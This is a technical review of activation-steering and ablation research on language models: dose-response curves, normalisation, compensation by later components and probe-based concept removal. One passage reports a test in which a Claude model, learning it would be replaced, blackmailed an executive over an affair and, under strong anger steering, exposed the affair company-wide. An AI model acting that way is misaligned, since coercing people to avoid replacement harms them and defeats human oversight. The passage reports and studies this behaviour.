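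At very large strengths, the simplified model puts nearly all its probability on the tokens with the highest log-odds, and its cross-entropy keeps growing. In a transformer, the cross-entropy levels off because each layer normalises its input to a standard length. This keeps the contributions of later layers bounded however large s becomes, while the added vector s·v grows until it dominates the residual stream. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits then approach those the model would compute from v alone, so the output no longer depends on the prompt.

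For example, suppose two prompts have activations (3, 4) and (−2, 5), and v = (1, 0). Scaled to length 1, the activations are (0.60, 0.80) and (−0.37, 0.93). After steering with s = 100 and rescaling, they are (0.999, 0.039) and (0.999, 0.051), which are almost identical.

Normalisation can also produce a reversal in a behaviour that depends only on a direction perpendicular to v. Suppose behaviour B depends on the second coordinate of the first prompt's activation after rescaling. Before rescaling, this coordinate is 4 at every steering strength along v. After rescaling, it is 0.50 at s = −10, 1.00 at s = −3, 0.80 at s = 0, 0.55 at s = 3 and 0.29 at s = 10. It peaks at s = −3 because this strength cancels the activation's component along v, which makes the vector as short as possible before rescaling. A cross-effect can therefore be large, and even reverse, when the geometric overlap is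 zero.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven transformers, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 3 families. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics, and plotted the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most likely at s = 200. Most of these probabilities rose and then fell, and a few kept rising, as the theorem predicts.

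The theory matches the experiments less closely than it seems to. When the researchers steered the final layer, the tokens that came to dominate generally had extreme log-odds, but when they steered intermediate layers, the dominant tokens usually did not. The final layer feeds almost directly into the logits, like the vector h in the simplified model, whereas an intermediate layer feeds into further nonlinear layers. Steering effects still rise and fall at intermediate layers, even though the theory no longer predicts which tokens will dominate there, so other mechanisms may contribute to the pattern.

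For whole concepts, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and asked another language model, Gemma 3 12B, whether each completion expressed the concept. They describe the resulting curves as "mostly sigmoidal" and say that across the additional models, concepts and layers the prediction was "more often true than false". The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, and erratic when early layers were steered. Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models. In some cases the most probable token over a range of strengths was a punctuation mark, and the text degenerated before it became closely related to the concept.

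In one false reversal, the measured amount of evil rose, dipped and rose again when researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil. The first rise came largely from text containing words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. Its original instructions allowed a positive answer for a single related word. After the researchers gave the judge examples of what not to count, most of the first rise disappeared.

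The cross-entropy predictions were more accurate. On a million tokens of web text, every model's cross-entropy followed a U-shaped curve around s = 0 and leveled off at large strengths.

### Straight lines over a narrow range

Other researchers have reported nearly straight curves. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steered 14 models along directions for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used seven strengths, from −0.2 to 0.2 times the average length of an activation at the steered layer. They measured each model's average rating on a moral questionnaire, weighting the five possible answers by their probabilities. The rating changed approximately linearly with the strength in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern.

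The way they chose the layer favours this result. For each combination, they fitted a straight line at every candidate layer, kept only layers with a positive slope, a p-value of at most 0.05 and an R² (the share of variation in the scores that the line accounts for) of at least 0.90, and then took the one with the steepest slope. The 68 combinations are therefore those in which at least one layer responded almost linearly, and the result doesn't show that most layers do. The filter was sensible because without it, noise at very early layers could produce steep but meaningless slopes.

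A response can also curve considerably and still give a linear fit with an R² of 0.90. If the true response were tanh(10s), whose slope at s = 0.2 is only 7% of its slope at zero, a straight line fitted at the seven strengths that Yu and colleagues used would still have an R² of 0.94. Some of their fits were better than this, including those for care, fairness and sanctity in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which all had R² values above 0.97.

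A narrow range also makes a straight line more likely, because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. Yu and colleagues deliberately stayed within strengths that preserved general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, no model lost more than 2.25 percentage points within that range, while one lost 5.2 points outside it, at s = −0.4. Their results are therefore compatible with the curves levelling off at higher strengths. The shape of a curve also depends on the score used, since a probability-weighted rating can rise smoothly while the probability of a middle answer, such as 3 out of 5, rises and then falls.

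### Flips and collapse

In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) found much more abrupt changes in nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Jeong added emotion vectors at every layer, at five strengths from 0.005 to 0.05 times the length of the activations. On the resulting curves, Jeong describes a flip point where the behaviour changes, a "sweet spot" where steering works best, and a collapse point where the text breaks down.

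The clearest flip occurred when Jeong steered GPT-2 from aggression towards calm. At a steering strength of 0.01, a separate emotion classifier gave the generated text a 94.5% probability of expressing anger. At 0.02, the probability of anger was 4.1%, and that of joy had risen from 0.1% to 52.7%.

The text could have changed abruptly even if nothing inside GPT-2 did. Jeong generated text by always taking the most probable next token, so a tiny change in the logits can alter one early word, which can change everything after it. The result is a threshold imposed by the scoring, as in earlier examples, and it could lie anywhere between 0.01 and 0.02. Recording the token probabilities before the first changed word would show whether they were moving smoothly.

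Steered text can collapse into incoherence or into repetition. Jeong compared the perplexity of the generated text at the lowest and highest steering strengths. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, and it is high when a language model assigns low probability to the words in a text. For the base version of Llama-3.2 3B, it rose from 15 to 1,870, and the text became incoherent. For the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 1B, the output degenerated into repetition, and perplexity fell from 60.5 to 19.6 because repeated words are easy to predict. Perplexity also fell for the base version of Gemma-2 2B, from 29.8 to 5.0, but Jeong classes that model's output as coherent. A check for collapse therefore needs a measure of repetition as well as perplexity.

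The effect of steering depends on its direction as well as its strength. According to *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a post on the forum LessWrong, steering towards calm left most outputs coherent at a strength where random directions made the model incoherent.

### When one behaviour replaces another

A measured behaviour can also decline because the model starts to do something more extreme. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write short stories about characters who felt it, averaged the activations on those stories, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the directions in which activations on emotionally neutral text varied most.

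Anthropic's researchers then steered an early version of the model in a test where it works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that an executive is about to replace it with another system and is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him in 22% of cases. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that moderate steering toward anger increased blackmail. At high strengths, the model instead exposed the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the secret to threaten him.

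So the blackmail curve reverses, but a broader measure, such as whether the model used the affair against the executive at all, might keep rising. This resembles the example of "glad" and "ecstatic", but with courses of action instead of words. Competition between outcomes may be enough to explain the reversal, without a separate representation that opposes blackmail. To find out, a researcher would need to record every outcome at each steering strength, including exposure, compliance and incoherent text.

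Such a change is easy to overinterpret, as a similar pattern in a small model shows. *Does GPT-2 have a fear direction*, also on LessWrong, tried to reproduce in GPT-2 what Anthropic had found in Claude. At a steering strength of 10 the model repeated that it "was so confused", and at 15 that it "was so angry". The post declines to call this a genuine reversal. GPT-2 tends to fall into loops whenever its activations are unusual, and the steering may only have pushed it from one common phrase to another.

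### When the model corrects itself

Some models recover from steering while it is still being applied. A 2025 study by Jack Lindsey suggests that models can sometimes detect artificial changes to their activations. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) builds on that study and examines whether any such ability affects what a model writes.

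Researchers asked five models to explain how to do everyday tasks while steering them towards an unrelated topic. They took the steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In one example, they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions while it answered a question about probability. Its answer began with standing and sitting, but then it wrote that it had made a mistake and started again, mostly on topic.

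Features differ in how strongly they affect the output, so McKenzie and colleagues steered each one at the strength where the model's first attempts averaged 30 out of 100 for relevance. Of 4,877 responses from Llama-3.3-70B at these strengths, 7.4% contained a restart and 3.8% contained a restart that improved the answer. In the smaller models, restarts improved the answer in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart.

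A sweep over ten steering strengths, from well below the typical threshold to well above it, produced 2,262 responses, or about 226 at each strength. Successful self-correction peaked at 1.0%, at a strength slightly below the threshold.

That is about two of 226 responses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 3.2%. One more success would have raised the rate by almost half a percentage point. Restarts, successful or not, peaked at 2.7%, or about six responses. McKenzie and colleagues also report that 83% of restarts succeeded at a slightly lower strength. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures, since 83% requires at least five successes in six restarts, or 2.2% of 226 responses. The sweep alone is therefore weak evidence for the exact position or height of the peak.

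The general shape is still plausible. Self-correction requires a mistake, and an unsteered model makes few. It also requires enough coherence to notice the mistake and write something better, which very strong steering destroys. Suppose that at three increasing steering strengths, the chance of drifting off topic is 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance of remaining coherent is 90%, 50% and 10%. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 9%, 25% and 9%, which rises and then falls even though each separate chance moves in only one direction.

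McKenzie and colleagues also copied the off-topic beginnings of steered responses into an unsteered model and let it continue. The unsteered model tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model, and about 95% of its attempts succeeded, compared with about half for the steered model. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger an attempt at correction, and steering makes the model less likely both to try and to succeed.

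The second experiment measured how relevant the model's steered text was after it corrected itself. The text scored 8.7 for relevance when the model began a response from scratch, 30.4 when it continued from an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 when it continued from one of its own corrections, with steering active throughout. Having on-topic text to continue from thus accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The other half might come from internal mechanisms that resist the steering, or from the wording of the correction, which could guide the model better than an ordinary passage does.

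### What averages hide

The sweep used the same strength for every feature, and McKenzie and colleagues think this is why restarts peaked at 2.7% instead of the 7.4% they found with individual thresholds. At any shared strength, some features have already reduced the output to gibberish while others have barely affected it. When features have narrow peaks at different strengths, their average has a lower and broader peak than any one of them.

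The same problem arises with prompts. According to the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, a token's peak depends on its starting probability and those of its competitors, so one steering vector produces peaks at different strengths for different prompts. Consider a second prompt for which "table", "glad" and "ecstatic" start at 50%, 40% and 10%. Their log-odds are unchanged, but "glad" now peaks at s = 0.8 instead of 2.25. These are its probabilities for the two prompts:

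| Steering strength (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 9.0% | 20.1% | 31.5% |
| Second prompt | 40.0% | 46.7% | 33.2% |
| Average | 24.5% | 33.4% | 32.3% |

Between s = 1 and s = 2 the average is almost constant because the effect is still growing for one prompt and shrinking for the other. A researcher who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the effect had levelled off.

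Averaging across prompts can also make abrupt changes look gradual. If a behaviour switches on at s = 1 for one prompt, 2 for another, 3 for a third and 4 for a fourth, its average frequency rises in equal steps from 25% to 100%. The average would look the same if all four prompts responded gradually, so only the curves for individual prompts can distinguish the two cases.

An average across prompts can reverse even when no individual prompt does. Suppose a behaviour appears at s = 1 for half the prompts and disappears at s = 3 for the other half. Its average frequency rises from 50% to 100%, then falls back to 50%. Steering seems to strengthen the behaviour and then suppress it, although each prompt changes only once.

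Pooling different models carries the same risk. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* describes a vector for the contrast between judging actions by rules and judging them by consequences. In Mistral-7B, steering strength correlated with the model's moral stance at −0.97. The same method had no detectable effect in Gemma-2-9B. Averaging the two results would give a moderate response that neither model has. The paper recommends reporting the direction of an effect and the shape of its dose-response curve, not just its size at one strength.

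### When a reversal is evidence about separateness

Each of these explanations predicts something that a researcher can check:

| Cause of the reversal | What would identify it |
|---|---|
| Competing tokens gain probability faster | The log-ratio between tokens doesn't reverse, and the concept's total probability keeps rising |
| Normalisation shrinks the component that the behaviour depends on | The component is constant before rescaling, while the whole activation gets longer |
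| The judge counts the wrong outputs | The reversal disappears when people or a stricter judge score the same texts |
| The text becomes incoherent | Repetition or perplexity changes sharply at the strength where the behaviour declines |
| A more extreme behaviour takes over | Another outcome rises by as much as the measured one falls |
| The model corrects itself | Restarts become more common, and blocking the features involved weakens the reversal |
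| Prompts or features respond at different strengths | Individual curves only rise or only fall |
| Chance | The reversal disappears in a larger sample |

Several causes can operate together, and some of the checks for them can mislead. For example, scoring only the coherent outputs, to rule out incoherence as the cause, could produce a reversal by itself. Strong steering determines which outputs remain coherent, so at high strengths the sample may come mainly from prompts on which the steering had little effect.

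If steering towards A first increases and then decreases behaviour B, and neither competition nor normalisation accounts for the change, B is not functionally separate from A in the strict sense. A curve that only rises would show the same thing, so the reversal adds information only if the rise and the fall depend on different parts of the network. The curve can't establish that. Establishing it requires a second intervention that removes the part suspected of causing the fall and leaves the rise intact.

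McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic answers, and removed them while steering Llama-3.3-70B. The share of responses in which the model restarted its answer fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, but the average score of the first attempt hardly changed (26.3 to 27.4). Steering still pushed the model off topic about as much as before, and the model corrected itself less often. This is better evidence of partly separate mechanisms than the peak in the sweep. However, they removed the features only at each steering direction's threshold strength. Repeating the removal at all ten strengths, with far more than 226 responses at each, would show whether these features are responsible for the shape of the curve.

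## Measuring the dose, and how the rest of the network responds to it

Researchers usually plot a sweep with the multiplier they set, s or f, on the horizontal axis. But the same multiplier can change one activation a lot and another hardly at all. Later layers also react to the change and can undo part of it. Both problems alter the slope of a cross-effect curve, so either can make shared representations look separate, or the reverse.

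### Steering changes both angle and length

Suppose a researcher adds s units of a unit direction u to an activation of length r, whose cosine with u is c. The component along u rises from rc to rc + s, and the perpendicular part stays the same. The new cosine is

(rc + s) / √(r² + 2rcs + s²)

and the denominator is the new length. Here are three invented activations, all steered with s = 10:

| Length before | Cosine before | Cosine after | Length after |
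|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.71 | 14.1 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.24 | 41.2 |
| 10 | −0.6 | 0.45 | 8.9 |

The first activation turns by 45° and the second by 14°. The third gets shorter because part of the added vector cancels a component that pointed in the opposite direction.

Lengths do vary this much in some models. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured them in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The lengths varied moderately from prompt to prompt in most Llama and Qwen models and far more in Gemma. In Llama and Qwen, the first token of a prompt also had an unusual length, so a fixed s gives different doses even within one prompt.

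To separate the effect of changing an activation's direction from that of changing its length, they steered each model towards truthfulness, positive sentiment or non-toxicity at a layer three quarters of the way through. Spherical steering rotates each activation until its cosine with u reaches a target, keeping its length fixed. Matched addition adds the multiple of u that gives the same cosine and lets the length change, so the two methods' results differ only in length. For an activation that starts perpendicular to u, matched addition increases the length by 0.5% at a target cosine of 0.1, by 15% at 0.5 and by 40% at 0.7.

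At high target cosines, spherical steering raised perplexity much more than matched addition did, and it lowered MMLU accuracy more. Aparin and Gaintseva then multiplied the length of the rotated activations by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. At a target cosine of 0.7, raising the multiplier from 1.0 to 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the steered concepts stayed within about 2.5 percentage points. Likewise, probes trained on direction alone detected the concepts about as well as probes trained on whole activations, while probes trained on length alone did little better than chance.

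Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that length limits how much information an activation can hold. Another, more mechanical explanation is that later layers normalise their inputs, so the first layer after the intervention computes the same output whatever the activation's length. Adding that output then changes a long vector's direction less than a short one's. Lengthening every activation by 20% therefore has the same effect on the final prediction as shrinking every later layer's contribution by a sixth. Smaller contributions may help because those layers are working from an unusual input.

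Length mattered less for ordinary steering, which adds the same vector to every token. Restoring the original lengths afterward barely changed the results, so extra length may help only when every token is forced to the same high cosine. The experiments used only one layer per model and one method of finding directions. Still, researchers can easily report the average cosine and the average change in length alongside s, and these are much easier to compare across models than s.

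### Changes of equal size

Another way to equalise doses is to match how far each intervention moves an activation. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) did this in eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. They either rotated every activation in a random direction or scaled it up or down, moving it the same distance in both cases. For an activation of length 20, which is typical of these layers, a distance of 5 means rotating it by about 14° or changing its length by 25%.

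At a distance of 1, rotation raised the model's cross-entropy by 0.368 and scaling raised it by only 0.009, a ratio of about 43. At a distance of 20, the increases were 7.75 and 5.43, a ratio of 1.4. The comparison at 20 separates direction from length less cleanly, because activations in these layers have lengths of about 15 to 25, and shortening one of length 15 by 20 units reverses its direction.

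The order reversed on a grammar test, where the model should prefer "the dogs run" to "the dogs runs". At a distance of 5, scaling cut accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation cut it only to 87.9%, even though that rotation raised cross-entropy by 3.76, which multiplies perplexity by about 43. So whether scaling or rotation is the larger dose depends on the behaviour measured.

Changes of equal size also grew by different amounts as they passed through the network. By the final layer, the rotated activations were 124 units from their original values and the scaled ones were 39, although part of this growth came from repeating the perturbation in eight layers. In TinyLlama-1.1B the first result was reversed, and small changes of length damaged cross-entropy about five times as much as rotations did. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the model's different type of normalisation is the cause,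 but one model isn't enough to establish this. A random control vector may therefore be a much weaker or stronger intervention than a steering vector of the same length.

### What replaces the removed activation

Ablating a component means replacing its value with another, which researchers have to choose. Partial ablation shrinks the component along u towards zero, but zero isn't necessarily neutral. If the component normally lies between 4 and 6, a value of zero may never have occurred in training.

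Li and Janson (2024) describe the main alternatives in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Mean ablation replaces the component's value with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with the value from another random prompt. Counterfactual ablation uses the value from a matched prompt that differs only in the information of interest.

A replacement can do harm by deleting information about the prompt, and it may also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. For example, resampling could give the network the internal state for "Paris" when the prompt is about Rome. To reduce spoofing, they propose optimal ablation, which uses gradient descent to find the constant that changes the model's predictions least on average. Any constant deletes everything the component conveyed about the prompt, so if another constant does more damage, the excess must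 come from spoofing.

They compared these methods on GPT-2 small using indirect object identification, a task in which the model reads a sentence about one person giving something to another and should finish it with the recipient's name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. So for a typical component, most of the damage from zero ablation came from inserting a zero rather than from removing the component's information.

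The best constant for optimal ablation depends on the task, which can bias a test of separateness. If a researcher removes A by substituting the constant that least damages behaviour B, she measures the smallest effect on B that any constant could produce. She should instead fix one constant in advance and use it for both behaviours.

### A scale with a neutral point

Ahmad and colleagues place all of these replacement values on a single scale. They pair each prompt x with a partner x′ of the opposite class, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If a component's activation is a(x) on one and a(x′) on the other, the midpoint and the contrast are

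m = (a(x) + a(x′)) / 2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

and replacing the activation with a value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

At λ = +1, the component keeps its original value. At 0, it is at the midpoint, which favours neither class, and at −1 it takes its partner's value. Doses below −1 move it past that value, further in the direction of the opposite class.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4 and the contrast is −4, so zero ablation on the true statement gives a dose of 2(4 − 0)/(−4) = −2. This produces a signal for "false" twice as strong as the false statement does, rather than removing the signal for "true". On the false statement the contrast is +4, so the same ablation gives a dose of +2 and doubles the existing signal. The two doses average zero, although neither ablation is neutral.

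Here are the doses for the true statements in this pair and two others. The mean of all six activations is 3.

| Activation on true statement | Activation on false statement | Midpoint | Dose from zero ablation | Dose from mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 4.5 | 3.5 | 4 | −8 | −2 |

Mean ablation does nothing to the second true statement, whose activation already equals the mean. It overshoots on the third because the contrast there is small, so even a modest change is a large dose. With resampling, the dose also depends on chance. If the researcher draws a replacement for the first true statement from these six activations, its dose could range from +1 to −2.5.

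Partial ablation has the same problem. Removing a fraction f from the three true statements gives doses of 1 − 3f, 1 − 1.5f and 1 − 9f, so the statements reach the neutral point at f = 0.33, 0.67 and 0.11. Even if behaviour B failed abruptly at λ = 0 on every prompt, a plot against f would still show a gradual decline. Steering also has this problem because adding s to the component gives a dose of 1 − 2s/Δ, which depends on the contrast.

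This scale works only for prompts that have a partner differing only in A. Prompts that test behaviour B may have no obvious partner of this kind, which leaves λ undefined. Even where λ is defined, it measures how much of A's signal is left, so two interventions with the same λ could disturb B by different amounts.

### Measuring one component while changing another

Ahmad and colleagues built the scale to study compensation, also called self-repair, in which other components offset part of an ablation's effect. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple factual statements were true. Their score is the average logit of the correct answer's tokens (variants of "true" or "false") minus that of the incorrect answer's tokens. They kept only the pairs that each model judged correctly, leaving 478 to 598 per model.

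In each model, one or two neurons did much of the work. Giving these neurons their partner's values removed 53% to 57% of the score. The researchers call them the core, and measure how a later component responds to them with a nested intervention:

1. Set the core to dose λ on prompt x and record the score.
2. Run the partner prompt with its core at the same dose, and record the later component's activation.
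3. Run x again with its core at λ, but give the later component the activation from step 2.

The contribution E of the later component is the score in step 1 minus the score in step 3. It is positive if the component supports the correct answer at that dose. The core has the same value in both runs, so its direct effect on the score cancels out.

Between λ = +1 and λ = −1, the contributions approximately follow what the researchers call an affine law:

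E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is a component's contribution when the core is neutral, fitted separately for true and false statements. γ is the change in the component's contribution per unit of dose. A component with positive γ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal, and one with negative γ is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal weakens.

The researchers tested 81 directions downstream of the core, including individual neurons and parts of attention heads. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 opposed the core's signal. This proportion may not be typical of these networks, because the researchers selected directions whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake".

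They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5. The held-out R² ranged from 0.65 in Mistral to 0.91 in Llama. Both new doses lie between fitted ones, so this tests interpolation. A quadratic curve predicted the same measurements better, as did straight lines between neighbouring points. The responses are therefore smooth and roughly, but not exactly, linear.

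Beyond full inversion, at λ = −1, the law breaks down. Only 10 of the 68 directions stayed on their lines past this point. For example, these are the contributions of one Qwen neuron on true statements:

| Dose (λ) | +1 | −1 | −3 | −5 | −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured contribution | −2.86 | −0.50 | 2.93 | 3.95 | 4.08 |
| Fitted line | −2.94 | −0.62 | 1.71 | 4.03 | 6.35 |

The neuron makes the correct answer less likely in the intact model, but more likely once the core pushes strongly toward the wrong one. Its response first rises faster than the line predicts, then levels off.

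The weights partly predict the strength of these responses. Ahmad and colleagues measured the alignment between the weights the core uses to write to the residual stream and the weights each later component uses to read from it. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of γ was between 0.55 and 0.82 in every model. This is evidence that geometry can predict a dose-response slope, although the relevant angle is between write weights and read weights, not between two concept directions. The alignment doesn't predict the sign of γ, and it correlates about as well with each component's contribution in the intact model.

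Most of this evidence comes from one true/false task, measured at a single token. The researchers also tried indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where seven of ten later attention heads followed the law, all with negative slopes. Another head had a curved response, but it became nearly straight when they also controlled a second head that carried most of the core's signal to it. A curved response can therefore come from an intermediate component that the researcher did not control.

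### Does a backup switch on?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating components are always active, pushing against the core, and that weakening the core merely reduces that push. Researchers have often described these components as backups that are inactive until something fails. If they switched on only after a failure, the response would have a threshold, but the nearly straight lines Ahmad and colleagues found show no sharp threshold.

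Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, provide a second test. Earlier work on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small had identified three "name-mover" heads, which write the correct name to the output, and eight backup heads. Gong and colleagues scaled down the outputs of the name-movers by a fraction f and measured the backups in two ways:

| Fraction of name-mover output removed (f) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
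|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of backup outputs, relative to the intact model | 1.000 | 1.038 | 1.077 | 1.114 | 1.150 |
| Further loss in score from ablating a backup | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

About a quarter of the total increase on each measure appeared in the first quarter of the dose, and the later steps were almost the same size. Random heads barely changed in output size, and ablating them mattered slightly less as the dose increased. These figures fit a response that was already present much better than one that switches on, although the paper calls the backups dormant.

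In the intact model, however, the eight backup heads together already added 0.57 to the score, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. They therefore support the correct answer from the start rather than oppose it, and they support it more when the name-movers weaken. Ahmad and colleagues use "counterweight" to describe only the slope of a response, so the term covers both these heads and the Qwen neuron. There is good evidence for a standing response that offsets losses, but only some components show opposition in an intact model.

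Switches remain possible because these results are averages, and thresholds that differ across prompts can average out to a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues' calibrated scale removes the part of this variation that comes from unequal doses, but they too average over hundreds of pairs. The two studies rule out a sharp threshold common to all prompts, but ruling out switches altogether would require curves for single components on single prompts.

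Part of the compensation occurs because ablation shortens the residual stream, which normalisation then rescales. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation scale at its values from the intact network, the backups kept about 81% of their increase in importance. In three components that Ahmad and colleagues checked, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change. The difference isn't surprising, since swapping in a partner's activation doesn't necessarily shorten the stream the way deleting a component does.

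### How compensation hides shared machinery

Removing the three name-mover heads from GPT-2 small lowers its score by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the eight backup heads instead lowers it by 0.30, but removing all eleven lowers it by 1.30. Someone who ablated only one group at a time would conclude that the behaviour hardly depends on either.

The interaction, calculated as for two ablated directions, is 1.27 − 2.29 − 2.27 + 2.57 = −0.72. Compensation makes the interaction negative because the first ablation makes the other component more important, whereas overlap made it positive in the earlier linear example. When both occur, they can cancel, so an interaction near zero is not good evidence that two representations are separate.

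Compensation can also distort a single sweep. Suppose behaviours A and B depend equally on the same component, and each unit of dose directly costs both of them 4 points. B also has a counterweight that restores 3 points per unit but can restore no more than 3 in total:

| Dose in arbitrary units | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for A | 20 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Score for B | 20 | 19.5 | 19 | 15 | 11 |

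Up to a dose of 1, B's score falls a quarter as fast as A's, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that B uses the component much less. Testing smaller doses wouldn't help, because the ratio is the same at all of them. If the counterweight switched on only after a substantial loss, small doses would reveal that A and B depend on the component equally. The evidence for standing responses therefore suggests that researchers can't avoid compensation by using small doses.

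At a dose of 1, the counterweight reaches its limit and B starts to fall as fast as A. B depended on the component at smaller doses too, but the bend in its curve makes the dependence appear to start there. Larger doses can thus reveal sharing that smaller ones hide. However, the responses Ahmad and colleagues measured saturate mostly at doses that push the core beyond its values on ordinary prompts, and at those doses a fall in B might also reflect general damage.

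A better approach is to stop the compensating components from responding. After removing the name-movers, Gong and colleagues fixed the eight backups at their intact-model outputs, and the score fell by a further 0.57. This confirms that the backups' response was preserving the behaviour. To test separateness, a researcher could sweep A's direction with and without B's later components fixed in this way. If the cross-effect is larger when they are fixed, compensation was masking part of it.

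It is hard to know which heads to hold fixed. Gong and colleagues also measured how much each head directly added to the score. Removing the name-movers took away 2.52 points. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads then rose by 1.11 points, and that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17. About half of the recovery therefore came from heads outside the known backup group, and holding only the known backups fixed would have missed this half.

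Whether to fix them depends on the question. If the researcher wants to know whether she can remove A without changing B, compensation is part of how the network behaves and she should leave it alone. A flat curve then shows that A and B are functionally separate over the doses tested. If she wants to know whether A and B use the same machinery, a flat curve could just mean that something else compensated for the loss.

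## Removing more and more directions

A strength sweep gradually weakens one direction or one fixed subspace. In a rank sweep, the experimenter removes directions completely, one after another, and records the model's behaviour after each removal. The dose is k, the number of directions removed, and f stays at 1.

The difference matters because partial ablation destroys no information. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Accuracy* that the operation is invertible for any f below 1. For example, removing 90% of the first coordinate of (3, 4) gives (0.3, 4), and a later layer could recover the original by multiplying that coordinate by ten. At f = 1 the result is (0, 4), and nothing can recover the 3 from it. A strength sweep therefore tests how later layers, whose weights are fixed, respond to a weaker signal. A rank sweep can test how they respond when the signal is gone,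 if the removed directions contained all of it.

The steps of a rank sweep are rarely equal in size because activations vary much more along some directions than others. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) therefore plots its results against the total squared change in the activations, divided by their total squared distance from their mean. On this scale, 0.1 means the edit is a tenth as large as the natural variation.

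### Iterative nullspace projection

The best-known way to choose the directions is iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Remove every activation's component along the probe's weight vector.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common class.

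Step 2 moves every activation into the probe's null space, which is the set of vectors for which the probe's weighted sum is zero. For a concept with two classes, each round removes one direction. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones because the activations no longer vary along those.

Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to remove information such as gender from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds of removal. But a small nonlinear network trained on the same vectors reached 85.0%, so they still contained gender information that linear classifiers could no longer detect.

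Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used the method to test what information a model uses, and called this amnesic probing. They erased a property such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, passed the edited activations to the layer that predicts words, and measured how the predictions changed. They found that a probe could easily read a property even when the model did not rely on it for its predictions.

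### The refit check

Researchers often train a probe, ablate its direction once, and take the change in behaviour as a measure of how much the model depends on the concept. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, objects that a single ablation usually leaves the concept in place.

Suppose an activation stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses only the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate gives (0, y). The original probe no longer works, but a new probe trained on the ablated activations can read y perfectly from the second coordinate. The model's behaviour collapses if later layers use the first coordinate and stays the same if they use the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because the activation still contains y after the removal.

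The refit check consists of training that new probe. If it is as accurate as the original, the ablation hasn't removed the concept.

Jiang ran the check on small networks with four layers and 128 numbers per activation. The networks were of five types: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates an internal state instead of using attention), and two older recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU. They learned three tasks:

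- **Parity:** say whether a string of binary digits has contained an odd or even number of ones so far.
- **S3:** track the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements.
- **Dyck-2:** count how many brackets are currently open.

Jiang had 60 networks, from four training runs for each of the 15 combinations. After Jiang removed one probe direction and refitted the probe, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of the networks. On the bracket task, removing this direction reduced the networks' accuracy by nearly a third, but the bracket count could still be recovered with a new probe as well as before.

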